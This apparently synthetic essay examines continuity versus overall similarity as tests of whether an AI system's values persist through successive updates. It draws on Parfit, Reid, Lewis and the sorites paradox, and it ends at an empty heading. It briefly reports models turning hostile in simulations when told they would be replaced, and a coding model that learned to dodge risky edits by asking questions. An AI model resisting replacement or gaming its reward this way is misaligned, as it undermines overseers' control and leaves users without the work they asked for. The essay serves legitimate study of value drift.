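# Continuity and overall similarity as tests of whether an AI system's values have stayed the same

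## How small updates can add up to different values

Continuity and overall similarity are two tests of whether an AI system has kept its values through a series of changes. Values pass the continuity test if each change left them nearly as they were, and the overall similarity test if they are close to those of an earlier system, regardless of the changes in between. The two tests usually give the same result after a single small change, but they can give opposite results after many. A developer who has promised that a system's values will stay the same has to know which test the promise refers to.

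Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant on cases where misleading the user would be convenient, and version 0 declines to mislead in 96% of them. Each of the next 20 updates lowers that rate by 2 percentage points. Before each release, the developer compares the new version with the one it replaces and accepts a fall of up to 3 points. Every update passes, and version 20 declines to mislead in 56% of cases. If the developer had instead compared each version with version 0 and accepted a fall of up to 10 points, the sixth update would have failed.

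| Version | Declines to mislead | Fall from previous version | Fall from version 0 | Limit of 3 points per step | Limit of 10 points in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 94% | 2 | 2 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 86% | 2 | 10 | pass | pass |
| 6 | 84% | 2 | 12 | pass | fail |
| 20 | 56% | 2 | 40 | pass | fail |

### Two criteria and two tests

An *update* is any training, or any change to memory or standing instructions, that turns one version of an AI system into the next. A *lineage* is a series of versions, each made from the one before or from its outputs. A version's *value profile* is the set of measured tendencies that describes its values in a given case.

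The profile in the example is a single rate, but real profiles have more parts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at successive points in their training. They drew five answers to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They define a model's value on a topic as the probabilities of these three stances, and its drift between two points in training as the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For one small model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 over a single phase of training.

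The *continuity criterion* counts two versions as having the same values if an unbroken chain of value-preserving updates links them. The *similarity criterion* counts them as having the same values if their value profiles are close enough when compared directly. A *stepwise test* applies the continuity criterion by checking each version only against its immediate predecessor, and a *baseline test* applies the similarity criterion by checking each version against one fixed earlier version. The *reference version* is the one a new version is compared with. In a stepwise test it changes with every release, which is how the developer in the example lost track of the 96%.

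Both tests measure how similar two versions are, so comparing a version with the one just before it is a similarity test with a recent reference version. A series of these comparisons is evidence of continuity, but only if each version came from the one before.

Both kinds of comparison exist in the literature on AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks with tools and memory. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a stepwise test, in which a pipeline keeps one official version of an agent and compares each candidate with it, counting the examples that go from pass to fail and from fail to pass. A successful candidate becomes the official version that later candidates are compared with. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) defines a measure of each kind. It describes an agent's state by which parts of its intended identity (name,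 role, constraints and so on) are active, and measures the distance between two states as the share of parts active in only one of them. "Identifiability" is 1 if the present state lies within a set tolerance of a fixed reference state, and 0 otherwise. "Continuity" is 1 minus the distance between successive states, averaged over a stretch of time.

Continuity can stay high while identifiability falls to 0. If an agent has ten such parts and loses one at each step, its continuity is 0.9 throughout. With a tolerance of 0.2, its identifiability reaches 0 at the third step, and after ten steps none of the intended identity is left.

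### Why closeness does not carry over

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Closeness within a limit is not transitive either. Versions 0 and 5 are within 10 points of each other, and so are versions 5 and 10, but versions 0 and 10 are 20 points apart.

The continuity criterion is transitive, because two unbroken chains that meet at one version form a longer unbroken chain. This also makes it very permissive. If a 2-point fall preserves values, then version 20 has the same values as version 0, and so would version 40, at 16%.

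Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "same". Numerical sameness is the relation a thing has only to itself. Qualitative sameness is the sharing of properties, and it comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry, a poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs, but two poodles are more alike. Numerical sameness is transitive, and so is exact likeness, which *Identity & identities* notes is another ordinary meaning of "identical". Approximate likeness is not transitive, and it is all that anyone can expect between two versions of a trained model.

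Sameness of values is qualitative, so two systems built by different companies could have the same values, as two people can. An assistant can remain numerically the same, as one product with an unbroken history, while its profile goes from 96% to 56%. The continuity criterion is modeled on debates about numerical sameness, in particular about what makes someone the same person over a lifetime, where Derek Parfit gave overlapping chains of memory and intention a central place. Whether a criterion of that kind suits values is open to question. The similarity criterion is awkward too, because it needs a limit somewhere and nothing special happens between 86% and 84%.

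### How far small steps can go

A limit on each step does imply a limit on the whole, though a weak one. Write v₀ for the first version's rate and vₙ for the rate after n updates. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the separate changes, so if no update moves the rate by more than d,

|vₙ − v₀| ≤ |v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁| + … + |vₙ − vₙ₋₁| ≤ n × d.

With 20 updates and a limit of 3 points per update, the total change could be at most 60 points. The developer's stepwise test would have allowed a lineage that ended at 36%. To guarantee a total change of at most 10 points over 20 updates, the developer must limit each update to half a point (10/20). If a lineage has no planned end, no fixed limit above zero can bound the total change. The limits would have to shrink so that their sum stays finite, for example 5 points for the first update, 2.5 for the second, and so on.

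The same reasoning works for profiles with many parts, given an ordinary measure of distance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, prove a version of it for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Before each update, the developer declares which questions it is meant to affect, and any change to the answer to another question counts as "leakage". If the first and last models answer a question differently, at least one update must have changed the answer. So the share of all questions that no update was meant to affect, but that the first and last models answer differently, is at most the sum of the leakages. At 5% leakage per update, the sum reaches 100% after about 20 updates, and from then on the bound no longer rules out any amount of change.

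They also ran chains of four updates on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary training, answers outside the declared regions drifted from the original model's by 19.0% and 41.1%, respectively. Adding a training term that penalises departures from the answers of the model being updated reduced the drift to 4.3% and 5.8%. For these steadier chains, summing the certified limits for each step guaranteed only that drift stayed below 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the last model directly with the first lowered those limits to 5.2% and 6.8%. The chains were short and the answers were to exam-style questions, but the direct comparison gave a much tighter limit even after only four updates.

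Tightening the stepwise test to half a point would make it hard to apply, because measurement error can be larger than the limit. On a test of 1,000 independent cases, a rate of 96% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Using more cases can reduce this error, as can running both versions on the same cases, but some variation remains however much data is used. When Usama and Qadir reran unchanged models with the questions grouped differently for processing, 0.4% to 1.2% of the answers changed. This counts changes to individual answers, which is stricter than comparing two overall rates, but it still means limits much below 1% per update can't be certified on ordinary systems.

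A rule that blocks a release only when it detects harm can also miss small declines. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update whose decline slightly exceeded the permitted limit in one of 32 categories of cases. A rule of this kind released the update in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required positive evidence that the update was within the limit released it in 2.6%. Even the stricter rule covers only one release, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a series of individually tolerated declines can end far below the original model. They name three remedies but don't test them: a fixed reference version, a running budget for the total decline, or a target set in advance for the whole series.

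The bound describes the worst case, in which every step goes the same way, so it does not show that lineages do drift. Successive updates can also partly undo one another, as *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) found. Effects on performance, at least, can accumulate. In *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), continued training on a growing pile of documents first improved a model and later made it worse. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, put forward the stronger hypothesis that a system that starts with good values will generally lose them after enough successive modifications. A reader objected in a comment on the post that if the cause is training on task success, "drift" is the wrong word, because the developer is training towards a different goal. This distinction matters a good deal for prevention but less for the choice of reference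 version, since a stepwise test misses a steady push in one direction whatever its cause.

### Similar without being continuous

The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the developer notices that version 20 declines to mislead in only 56% of cases, discards it, and trains a new model from scratch, using nothing from the old ones, until it matches version 0's rate of 96%. The new model has version 0's values by the similarity criterion but not by the continuity criterion, because no chain of updates links the two. It passes a baseline test against version 0 but fails a stepwise test against version 20, from which it differs by 40 percentage points.

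The continuity criterion looks pedantic here, because if the aim was an assistant that declines to mislead, the retrained model meets it and version 20 does not. But a model's history may also matter. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes adapting to digital agents a leading account of personal identity, on which a person persists through lasting psychological traits sustained by the right kind of causal mechanism. A retrained model has the traits without the mechanism. There is also a practical reason to consider history, which is that a profile covers only what somebody measured. A model lightly modified from version 0 may have kept many tendencies that nobody tested, whereas a fresh model that matches on the tested ones could differ on any of the others.

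How strongly a system's descent from an earlier version suggests that its values have stayed the same depends on how contained the updates are, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In Usama and Qadir's experiments with narrow updates made by a common, lightweight training method, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell inside the region the update was declared to affect. Descent gives some reason to expect that untested tendencies survived, but a weaker one than the word "update" suggests.

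### Sameness, improvement and safety

Whether values have stayed the same is a separate question from whether they have improved. If the example ran in reverse, from 56% up to 96% in steps of 2 points, most people would call the result better. The distances would be unchanged, however, so the values at both ends would still count as the same under the continuity criterion and as different under the similarity criterion.

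Release rules tend to blend the question of whether a model has changed with the question of whether it has got worse. The rule Zhang and colleagues study limits only falls in score, so a model could change a great deal and still pass if its score rose. That may be what a release decision needs, but passing doesn't show that the model has stayed the same. One of Usama and Qadir's medical updates raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the answers there. Their method counts all of those changes as leakage, including any improvements.

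Safety is a separate question. Version 0 misleads users in 4% of the test cases. If those cases concern drug doses, it was unsafe from the start, and so is every later version that matches it. Version 6, however, might be safe enough where a person checks each answer. Usama and Qadir say the main risk of their own certificates is that people will read "certified" as "safe".

### Why long lineages are common

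*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating large language models, explains that retraining one from scratch costs too much to do often. Developers therefore have good reason to keep modifying the model they already have. They also train models on text that earlier models wrote. Bhatia and colleagues found that models trained on users' conversations with GPT-3.5 became more neutral across topics, probably because GPT-3.5 favoured neutral answers. A tendency can pass this way between models that share no other history.

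How often AI systems are updated varies. At the start of 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described most large models as frozen between updates, learning nothing from conversations in the meantime (*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*). Some systems are updated much more often. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' responses to it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, 20 updates take a little over four days. Before each release, the team runs a set of evaluations to check that the new version is not significantly worse than the last.

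One of Composer's tendencies has already drifted under this regime. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and nothing in the reward would ever have reversed the decline. The team noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

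## The old general who has forgotten his boyhood: lessons from personal identity

People also change a little at a time, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person from childhood to old age. One early answer is that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if, and only if, they can remember that person's experiences. Philosophers usually credit John Locke with this view, though Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, cites work that disputes this reading. According to Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, Locke claimed that a person can't have committed a crime unless they now remember it. If that were true, nobody could forget anything they had done, but Parfit replies that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning.

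Thomas Reid raised a neater objection in the eighteenth century. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer and captures an enemy standard, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The memory view then leads to a contradiction:

1. The officer remembers the boy's flogging, so the officer is the boy.
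2. The general remembers the officer's capture of the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the flogging, so the general is not the boy.

Direct memory is not transitive and identity is, so identity cannot consist in direct memory.

The versions of the assistant that loses 2 points with each update fit the same pattern. This pattern refutes the memory view, because if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general must be the boy, even though he has forgotten his boyhood. It is not a problem for values, since one version can be close to two others that are not close to each other. Reid's argument rules out closeness as an account of identity, but not as a test of whether values have stayed the same.

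### Parfit's repair

Parfit keeps the idea of direct links to the past but admits more kinds of link and lets them form chains. A direct psychological connection holds between an experience and a later memory of it, for example, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It also holds when someone simply goes on having a belief, a desire or some other psychological feature, which is the kind of link closest to the values of an AI system. Parfit's definitions build on one another:

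- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct connections. It comes in degrees, from a single connection to several thousand.
- *Strong connectedness* holds when there are enough direct connections. Parfit says that nobody can plausibly define "enough" precisely. But he counts it as enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.
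- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Write C(i, j) for the number of direct connections between a person on day i and the same body's occupant on day j, and c for the usual number over one day. There is continuity between day 0 and day n if

C(0, 1) ≥ c/2, C(1, 2) ≥ c/2, …, C(n − 1, n) ≥ c/2.

C(0, n) is unrestricted here and can be zero, so the general can be the same person as the boy without remembering anything the boy did. Parfit's full criterion of identity also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that no one else be continuous with the same earlier person. Both conditions matter once someone copies or retrains a model.

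A developer who borrowed Parfit's threshold would require each update to preserve at least half as many tendencies as an ordinary update does. Suppose a model has 1,000 measured tendencies and an ordinary update preserves 980 of them. The rule would then allow an update that preserved only 490. After ten updates that each preserved 49% of the surviving tendencies, fewer than one of the original 1,000 would be expected to remain. Parfit could also rely on ordinary human days being much alike, whereas a developer's threshold would fall if its usual updates became more disruptive.

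In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) compares the two relations to kinship. Birds are literally our relatives, because we share ancestors with them and "relative of" is transitive. But someone who leaves their money to their relatives can leave more to their children than to their cousins, and nothing to the birds. "Relative of" has no degrees, so it can't determine how much each relative should inherit. That depends on "close relative", which has degrees and is not transitive. Continuity, like "relative of", has no degrees, so knowing that version 20 descends from version 0 by acceptable steps tells us that they are related, but not how closely.

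### What continuity leaves out

If you believed that only continuity matters, Parfit argues, it should not trouble you to learn that in two days your only memories will be of tomorrow. Memory would still link each day to the next, yet most people would deeply regret losing every memory of their past lives. Likewise, a person could stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity. Most of us also value some aspects of our character and want them not to change. Here, Parfit writes, "we want connectedness, not mere continuity".

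His most useful case for model lineages is an imaginary community whose members reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. Eve divides into Secunda and Tertia, they divide in turn, and the fiftieth person in the line is Quinquagesima. Each new person is fully connected to the one before at the moment of division, but then memories fade, ambitions are fulfilled or replaced, and character gradually changes. Eve and Quinquagesima are psychologically continuous, but Quinquagesima has inherited only Eve's ability to speak and swim and her knowledge of general facts, and none of the features that distinguished Eve from everyone else. The fiftieth model in a lineage could likewise keep the first one's grammar and general knowledge but none of its distinctive values. Users notice fluency first, but it would not be evidence that anything else had survived.

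Parfit never quite settled whether connectedness matters more than continuity. In *Personal Identity*, a course handout on Parfit's 1971 article, Batty reports Parfit's early view that connectedness is perhaps the more important element in survival. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls connectedness more important "both in theory and in practice", but almost a hundred pages later he assumes that neither matters more, saying he knows of no argument for ranking them. His examples establish that continuity alone is not enough. He also says that continuity matters in its own right, but he doesn't argue for this in that passage.

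He does not treat every loss of connectedness as bad, either. If hypnosis removed your untidiness, your laziness, your fear of flying, your nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life, you would be much less connected to your past and might be delighted. He thinks the value of a relation to a future person depends on both the degree of connectedness and whether that person's features are good. Similarly, whether an AI system's values have changed is a separate question from whether they have improved.

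### Methuselah's overlapping selves

David Lewis raises a similar problem for identity with the case of Methuselah, in "Survival and Identity" (1976). The biblical Methuselah lived for 969 years. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, so that stretches of his life more than a century or so apart have almost no direct links. Lewis holds that a person is a largest possible group of "person-stages", or short stretches of a life, that are all related to one another in the way that matters for survival. If two stages must lie within 137 years of each other to be related in that way, a limit Lewis chooses for illustration, then every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a person. The moment he turns 500 is the end of a person who began at 363, the start of another who will last until 637, and part of the life of every person who began between 363 and 500.

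For the lineage of 20 updates and the limit of 10 points, the same method gives 16 overlapping groups: versions 0 to 5, 1 to 6, and so on up to 15 to 20. Version 5 belongs to six of them. This is an odd way to count sets of values, but it correctly keeps versions 0 and 20 out of the same group. Timothy Williamson looks instead for groups that do not overlap.

It is even odder as a way to count people. Lewis tried to soften the result by counting people as one while they share their present stage, so that there seems to be a single Methuselah at any moment. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this way of counting cannot rescue the view and leads to further absurdities.

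In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replies that Lewis confused two meanings of "a different person". "He will be a different person" usually means that the same man will have changed. "It will not be him any longer" means that someone else will have taken his place, which Parfit says requires a break in continuity, not just in connectedness. So Methuselah remains one person, however little he has in common with his younger self.

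This reply is convincing for persons. But it treats Methuselah as the same man only by allowing that he may have become a completely different kind of man, and a promise about an AI system's values concerns what kind of system it will be.

Parfit thought that very long lives would need a different way of speaking. He imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct connections last only about 500 years. If one of them said "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners could not assume that the speaker remembered the trip or had a similar character at the time. Such people might say instead that an earlier self had gone, and they would choose where one self ends and the next begins depending on the context. Parfit concedes that this suits only lives with sharp breaks, and that where connectedness declines smoothly "we must talk directly about the degrees". A developer whose system's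 values drift smoothly would likewise do better to report that version 20 is 40 points below version 0 than to argue over which version was the first with different values. Parfit's cases of a spectrum of tiny changes suggest that this question has no answer.

### When a model branches

In his best-known argument about identity, Parfit imagines an accident that fatally injures his body and the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember living his life. They are two people, so he cannot be identical with both, and picking one would be arbitrary. Parfit concludes that the best description is that neither is him.

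Yet the person who divides would have survived if only one half of his brain had been transplanted into a new body, and his relation to each of the two resulting people is exactly what it would have been then, except that it is no longer unique. Parfit writes this as PI = R + U. Personal identity (PI) is relation R, which is connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause, plus uniqueness (U), which means that R holds between one present person and only one future person. Adding a second link doesn't change the nature of the first, so Parfit takes R to be what fundamentally matters. He says division is about as good as ordinary survival, even though the original person would not be identical with anyone afterwards.

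*Parfit on Division* objects that this subtraction works only for someone who already accepts a purely psychological criterion. If the criterion also requires the same brain, removing uniqueness leaves psychological continuity plus the same brain. The objection has some force for persons, since many people care which body wakes up, but much less for values, because hardly anyone would say a model's values change when a company moves it to different chips.

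Models often branch into copies that are then updated separately. Suppose a model declines to mislead in 76% of cases, and two customers each start from a copy of it. Over ten updates, customer A raises the rate by 2 percentage points each time, to 96%, while customer B lowers it by 2 points each time, to 56%. Each update stays within a limit of 3 points, so it counts as value-preserving. An unbroken chain of these updates connects A's model to B's through the original, so by the continuity criterion all three have the same values, even though the customers' models are 40 points apart.

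Parfit avoids this result for persons by letting a chain run in only one direction in time. Two people on different branches of Eve's tree are both continuous with Eve, but not with each other. Under that restriction, A's and B's models each have the same values as the original, but not the same values as each other. This verdict is more sensible, but it gives up transitivity, which was continuity's advantage over direct memory.

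His other safeguard is the rule against rivals. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between us, not on what happens to other people. Parfit illustrates the point with a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. By this rule the replica is him, until scientists on a moon of Jupiter use the same blueprint to build another. At that moment he ceases to exist, though the people around him on Mars notice nothing. If the rule were applied to models, whether customer A's model has kept the original's values would depend on customer B's plans.

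Gustafsson found another fault in an early version of the rule, which covered only rivals that existed at the same time as one of the two people compared. Suppose customer B deletes its model after five updates. A's tenth version then has no rival existing at the same time, so it counts as the same as both the original and A's third version. But A's third version did have such a rival, so it does not count as the same as the original, and the rule fails to restore transitivity.

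| Rule for sameness | A's model and the original | B's model and the original | A's model and B's model | Two unaltered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain, in either direction in time | same | same | same | same |
| Unbroken chain, from earlier to later only | same | same | different | different |
| Unbroken chain from earlier to later, with no rival | different | different | different | different |
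| Within 10 points of each other | different | different | different | same |

The last column is a useful check because two unaltered copies of a model obviously have the same values. Neither copy descends from the other, so a chain that runs only forwards does not link them. Under the rule against rivals, neither copy even has the values of the original. That rule was meant to solve a problem about counting people, which doesn't arise for values because any number of systems can share them. The trouble with the customers' models is how far their values moved, and the first customer's model would have moved just as far if the second had never existed.

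Lewis treated division as he treated Methuselah, holding that there were two persons all along who shared their early stages. Parfit replied that if one of them dies soon after the division, the one who survives is the wrong person. Lewis (1983) answered in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that two persons who share a stage also share its thoughts, so neither can wish for survival on its own behalf alone. They can wish that at least one of them survives, or that both do. Lewis thought the weaker wish captured what people ordinarily want. He mentions a science-fiction insurance scheme that satisfies only the weaker wish. It records a person's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body.

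Developers already have that scheme, because they save copies of earlier models. An archived copy of version 0 ensures that at least one branch keeps its values. But a safety assurance needs the stronger reading, that every branch keeps them, because the archive doesn't protect someone using customer B's model.

### Descent and resemblance

Connectedness, unlike similarity, requires a causal link. In Parfit's example, a climber falls and is knocked unconscious. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, although people never remember the moments just before such an injury. The apparent memory is accurate, but it is not a real memory, because it came from the companion's report and not from the experience.

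*Parfit on Division* turns the contrast into two ratios:

degree of connectedness = direct connections that hold ÷ the most that could hold

degree of similarity = features in common ÷ features an exact replica would share

Only a causal link counts as a direct connection. If a distant planet happened to contain an exact double of you, your similarity to the double would be 1 and your connectedness to it would be 0.

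Parfit also distinguishes versions of his criterion by the causes they accept. The narrow version requires the normal cause, while wider versions accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. On the narrow version, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change comes from growing older or from experience, but not if it comes from unwanted "direct tampering with the brain". The narrow version is hard to apply to language models, since developers normally change them by direct tampering. Parfit thought that any cause would do, and he drew a comparison with artificial eyes. If a device reliably gives a blind person the same visual experiences that working eyes would, it hardly matters whether we call the result seeing.

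Reliability is also the part of the causal requirement worth keeping for values. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch to match version 0's rate of 96%. Because the developer chose that rate as the target, it is arguably causally linked to the new model's rate, at least on the widest version of the requirement. If the new model also matched version 0 on a tendency that wasn't tested, that would be luck, like the double's resemblance to you.

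*Parfit on Division* describes a machine that scans a woman called Cynthia today and, ten years later, builds an exact replica of her as she was when scanned. Her connectedness to the replica will be nearly complete, while her connectedness to her own self in ten years will be lower, about 0.78 on the invented figures. If connectedness were all that mattered, Cynthia should care more about the replica than about her own future, which seems decidedly odd. The corresponding verdict about values is not odd. If a developer restores version 0 from the archive after ten years of updates, the restored copy has version 0's values and the latest version may not, and nobody would call the latest version the better match because it had been running all along.

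### Who needs one owner for a life

People want identity to be transitive and one-to-one largely because of what they use it for. A court has to know whom to punish, and a pension fund whom to pay. If Parfit split into two people, both would want to write the book he had planned, which would be pointless, and the woman he loves could not give both of them the undivided attention she now gives him. Saving for old age makes sense as self-interest only if the old person will be you. These practices treat each life as belonging to one person, who stays the same person while nearly everything else changes, and continuity suits them well.

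Unlike personal identity, sameness of values doesn't require us to pick a single owner, so if two models both decline to mislead, nobody has to decide which of them the tendency belongs to. Some practical questions about AI do need an unbroken history, such as which company is responsible for what version 3 told a customer. But a record of releases can settle those questions even if later versions no longer have version 3's values. The theory of personal identity therefore supports the continuity criterion less than the criterion's long history suggests.

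Ordinary judgments about personal identity also give more weight to values than a focus on memory would suggest. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people whether a patient was still the same person after a brain transplant that had damaged a particular faculty. Participants judged that losing moral conscience reduced identity more than losing personal memories or the ability to recognize objects. They also ranked changes to moral traits among the most disruptive effects of hypothetical drugs that would each alter a single trait. A year later, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Patients seemed like different people mainly when their moral traits had changed, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Parfit felt similarly about himself and would rather have suffered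 amnesia than had surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character".

These results don't decide between continuity and similarity, because most of the imagined changes were single large ones, which fail both tests. The participants' sense of "same" is also unclear. Someone who says that a sick husband is not the same person may mean only that he has changed, as Parfit said in his reply to Lewis, and a wife who says this usually remains his wife. Still, the findings suggest that people who care whether someone is the same often care about how that person now treats others, which is a matter of similarity to an earlier character.

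However, human judgments of sameness are biased by whether a change seems good or bad. In *Personal Change and the Continuity of the Self* (2017), Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels asked people how various future changes would affect their sense of remaining themselves. Improvements disrupted it less than declines did, and declines were more disruptive for people who had expected to improve. If developers judge their models in the same way, a team that regards each update as an improvement will tend to feel that the model is still itself, however much it has changed. This is a reason to compare measured profiles with a fixed reference version rather than rely on the impressions of the people who made the changes.

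### Which self is the AI system?

It is usually clear whose values are in question with a person, but often unclear with an AI system. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists several things a user might be talking to: a single conversation, a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a persona, all the copies running at once, a family of successive models, or a model together with its tools and memory. An update can replace some of these and keep others. Retraining produces new weights, but the persona may persist, and a new model in the same family may keep little besides the name.

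These boundaries fit different criteria of sameness. A family of models persists by descent, so continuity is the natural test for it. A persona is a pattern of behavior, so it persists only while the behavior stays similar enough. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) surveys rival accounts that divide in a similar way. On one account, the mind in a conversation depends on information carried forward inside a single model, so switching models midway ends it even if the user sees one uninterrupted chat. On another, AI systems are artifacts, and two systems of the same kind are the same if people can trust them to the same degree in each context, even if their hardware or weights differ.

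This last account is close to the similarity criterion. It is transitive because it requires equal profiles, but allowing even small differences would bring back Reid's pattern.

An AI system can also have a view of its own boundaries, which affects what it does. The experiments behind *The Artificial Self* found that models generally prefer coherent identities, but different models favor different ones. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes one experiment that compared sensible identities with deliberately poor ones, including one that makes no sense on close reading, and another that varied the boundary and the degree of agency among broadly sensible identities. Telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity could change its behavior as much as giving it different goals.

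Researchers have provoked hostile behavior in simulations by telling models that new weights were about to replace theirs. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a model that identified with its whole model family might find replacement natural, more like growing older than like dying. That could make updates safer to carry out, but a model may regard its successor as itself even if the successor doesn't share its values. Because a new self-description can change behavior that much, an update needs the same tests as retraining even if the developer edits only the line of the standing instructions that tells an assistant what it is.

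## A hundred updates with no clear point of change: the sorites paradox

Suppose the assistant's developer tightens the limit on each update from 3 points to half a point, and 100 updates then lower the rate by exactly half a point each. Version 0 declines to mislead users in 96% of the test cases, and version 100 in 46%. Hardly anyone would say that version 100 has the original values, yet it is also hard to believe that any single half-point step made the difference. Together these two thoughts lead to a contradiction, because the following argument seems sound:

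1. Version 0 has the original values.
2. If any version has the original values, so does the next one.
3. Therefore, version 100 has the original values.

This is a *sorites paradox*, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry, the argument needs an ordered series, neighbors that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. Words with no clear boundary, such as "heap", "bald" and "old", are *vague*, and "has the original values" is vague too.

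The argument also runs backwards. Version 100 lacks the original values. If any version lacks them, so does the one before it. Version 0 therefore lacks its own values. Anyone who accepts arguments of this form has to say that each version both has and lacks the original values.

The continuity criterion moves the paradox from the versions to the updates. Its supporters might accept the conclusion because an unbroken chain of value-preserving updates links version 100 to version 0, but "value-preserving" is also vague. If a fall of half a point preserves values, then so does a fall of 0.51 points, and by the same reasoning so does a fall of 50 points in a single update.

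Each of the main responses does something different with the second premise, and each suggests a rule for approving updates.

| Response | What happens to premise 2 | Rule for approving updates |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One update makes it false, but nobody can know which | Stop while the case is still clear |
| Supervaluationism | It is false, but no particular update makes it false | Approve a version only if it passes wherever the line could reasonably go |
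| Degree theories | Each single step falls slightly short of the truth | Add up the shortfalls and keep to a budget |
| Restricted chaining | It is true, but nobody may apply it over and over | Never treat one approval as grounds for the next |
| Contextualism | It seems true of whichever two versions someone is comparing | Judge versions out of order, beside version 0 |
| Incoherence | It belongs to a phrase that has no consistent use | Promise measured rates instead |

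### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we don't know where they lie. On this view, there is a last version with the original values, perhaps version 31, and premise 2 is false because the next update changes those values. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could survey all of that use or work out how it fixes the boundary.

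Williamson replaces premise 2 with a weaker principle that allows a margin for error: if somebody *knows* that a version has the original values, then the next version has them too. If the next version lacked them, the judgment about the earlier version would have been right only by luck. This principle doesn't generate the paradox. If the developer knows that version 12 has the original values, it follows that version 13 has them, but not that anybody knows this, so nothing follows about version 14. To reach a conclusion about version 14, the developer needs new evidence that version 13 resembles version 0, which a stepwise test can't supply.

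Even supporters of epistemicism grant that it is counterintuitive, and it is especially so here. People have used the word "heap" for centuries, but few have discussed the original values of one company's assistant, so there is very little usage that could fix a boundary at version 31. But the advice to stop while the case is still clear makes sense whether or not the unclear range contains a hidden boundary.

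### A boundary, but no particular one

Supervaluationists hold that speakers have never settled where the boundary should go, so there is no hidden boundary. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness roughly as "deficiency of meaning" and counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it completely precise.

Suppose everyone agrees that a rate of 90% or more counts as the original values and that 70% or less does not. Then versions 0 to 12 clearly have the original values and versions 52 to 100 clearly lack them. The last version to have them could be any from 12 to 51, which gives 40 ways of making "the original values" precise. Under each of these, some update crosses the line, so it is true that some update ended the original values. But the update is different each time, so it is not true of any particular update that it ended them.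 If this is right, there is no single update that a review board could identify as responsible.

Unclear cases still have logical relations to one another. In Fine's example, a blob on the border between pink and red may be hard to classify, but it is certainly not both. Likewise, versions 25 and 30 are both unclear cases. But if version 30 has the original values, so does version 25, because it is closer to version 0. This is true for all 40 ways of drawing the line. A developer who releases version 30 as unchanged therefore can't consistently withdraw version 25 for having changed too much.

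In *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, Keefe (2021) uses the theory to advise reasoning from a premise only if it is true on every way of making it precise. Premise 2 is false on all 40 ways. The claim that version 12 has the original values is true on all 40, and the claim that version 13 has them is true on 39. A developer who followed this rule strictly would stop at version 12, only 6 points below the start. That is cautious, and Keefe allows that the right advice about premises in the unclear range is more complicated.

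### A hundred small doubts

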